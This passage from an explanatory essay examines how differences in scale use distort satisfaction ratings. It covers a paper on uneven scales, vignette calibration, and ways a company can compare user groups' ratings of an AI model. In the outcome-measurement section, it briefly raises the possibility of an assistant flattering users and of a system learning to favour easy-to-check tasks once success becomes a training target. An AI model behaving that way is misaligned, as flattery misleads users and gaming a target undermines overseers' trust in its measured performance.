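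Participants rated their own height, income and number of friends from 0 to 10, then reported which actual values they would call a 0, a 5 and a 10. These values differed a lot between people but, more reassuringly, did not seem to depend on what each person had. For example, richer participants did not appear to require a higher income for a 10. If this held in a large sample, it would count against the idea that people always set their scales by their own circumstances. But the researchers judged it from graphs, and a moderate relation could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

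The pilot also tested two styles of vignette. One described a life mainly through facts, such as income, marriage and back pain, and 78% of participants ranked the three lives in the intended order. The other described more of how the person felt, and all 64 participants who read it ranked the lives as intended. Agreement about order doesn't prove agreement about levels, which is where vignettes have failed in larger studies. The style also affects what a vignette can measure. A vignette that describes someone as generally happy specifies how satisfied that person feels, so it can help measure how readers turn satisfaction into numbers, but not how much satisfaction they would get from the same circumstances.

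All of these corrections assume that a person's ratings rise evenly with their feelings. *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, by Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur, examines what happens if they don't. The paper measures unevenness by the gaps in satisfaction between neighbouring answers:

C = √(variance of the gaps / largest possible variance)

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap covers the whole scale. On a five-point scale, C is 0.1 if the gap from 4 to 5 is 1.3 units and the other three gaps are 0.9 units each.

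To find realistic values of C, the researchers surveyed 1,268 people in the United Kingdom. They told a random half to treat the points on the scale as evenly spaced and compared the two halves' answers. They also compared people's ratings of their height and weight with the measurements, and had people draw their own scale with sliders. The four estimates of C were between 0.105 and 0.151, so scales were mildly uneven, although the location of the wider gaps differed by method.

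The researchers then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. For 18% of the estimates, some uneven scale with C below 0.15 would reverse the sign. The share was about 60% if any increasing scale was allowed. Almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed with C below 0.15. The relative sizes of effects were much less secure. For example, the estimated effect of unemployment compared with that of income could change tenfold within the plausible range.

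When two groups of raters share the same uneven scale, the group with the higher average rating can be less satisfied on average only if it has the larger share of ratings above some points on the scale and the smaller share above others. Suppose that everyone in group A rates an assistant 3 out of 5, while 60% of group B rate it 5 and 40% rate it 1. B's average rating is higher, at 3.4. But if the difference in satisfaction between ratings of 1 and 3 is more than one and a half times the difference between 3 and 5, A is more satisfied on average. That requires a C of only about 0.12. If everyone in B had rated the assistant 4 instead, no shared scale could reverse the order, however uneven it was.

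None of this covers differences in scale use between groups. An earlier version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable* explicitly assumes that all respondents use the scale identically, and the later version leaves differences in how much people stretch the scale to future work. A two-point gap between A and B can remain under every plausible unevenness in the scale and still come entirely from a shift in how one group uses it.

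### Practical options for a developer

The least ambitious option is to report each group's results separately. An A/B test within group B shows whether its members prefer the new version, as long as their scale use is stable. Separate results also reveal disagreements that a pooled average hides. But if A prefers system X, B prefers system Y, and the company can release only one, it still has to weigh the groups against each other. Small groups will have imprecise results, and the company must collect personal information to know who belongs to which group. Any grouping will also hide differences within groups, such as those between users like Ben and neighbours who do have a doctor.

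Measuring outcomes can distinguish cases that ratings alone cannot. If B's members give high ratings and also complete more of their tasks, greater benefit is a likely explanation. If they give high ratings but receive answers with more errors, the company should suspect low expectations, adaptation or flattery. Task success is a good measure for code that must run or a form that an office must accept, but a poor one for advice whose results take years to appear, and it is hardly useful at all for comfort or entertainment. Equal success rates can also hide unequal welfare, because a wrong medical answer harms Ben more than it harms Ana. If success becomes a training target, the system may learn to favour tasks that are easy to check.

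If the company must compare groups by their ratings, it can show the result under several assumptions about scale use. In the earlier example, A rated X 8 and Y 6.5, while B rated them 4.5 and 5.75. B's shift affects both of its ratings equally, so it cancels out when comparing X with Y, and only the assumed stretch matters.

| Assumed stretch of group B (A's is 1) | B's preference for Y, in points of satisfaction | Higher average satisfaction |
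|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | X, by 0.13 |
| 0.83 | 1.5 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 1.79 | Y, by 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Y, by 0.5 |

The most useful figure is the value at which the result changes. Here, Y is better if B's stretch is below 0.83, and anyone with evidence about B's stretch can compare it with that number. Similarly, if the stretches are equal, a two-point shift would fully explain the gap between B's 8 and A's 6. Among Benjamin and colleagues' American respondents, individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, so a two-point shift for a whole group would be surprising there. It might be less surprising between countries.

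This analysis is only as reliable as its range of assumptions. A wide range will leave most close comparisons undecided, and a company that chooses the range after seeing the results can get the answer it wants. The company should therefore publish the range and the evidence for it in advance. The assumed shifts and stretches also don't account for adaptation. The company could state how many points adaptation would have to contribute before B was worse served than A, but calibration questions provide no evidence about whether that number is realistic.

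Finally, a company can check whom a correction harms. Suppose it assumes a stretch of 0.5 for B and therefore releases Y instead of X. Each member of A loses 1.5 points of satisfaction. If the assumption is right, each member of B gains 2.5 points. If B's stretch is really 1, each gains only 1.25, and users as a whole end up slightly worse off. To find out which case it is in, the company can compare task success, complaints and cancellations in each group before and after the change. It should also check the effects on individual users, since Raj's method of shrinkage improved predictions overall but made them less accurate for 28% of raters.

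This check requires a measure other than ratings, and it will be least reliable for small groups and for needs that nobody knows how to measure. It can also favour inaction if the company examines only the people who lose from a correction, because leaving the ratings uncorrected harms people too. If B's stretch really is 0.5, each member of B loses 2.5 points whenever the company releases X, but a before-and-after comparison won't show this loss because nothing has changed.
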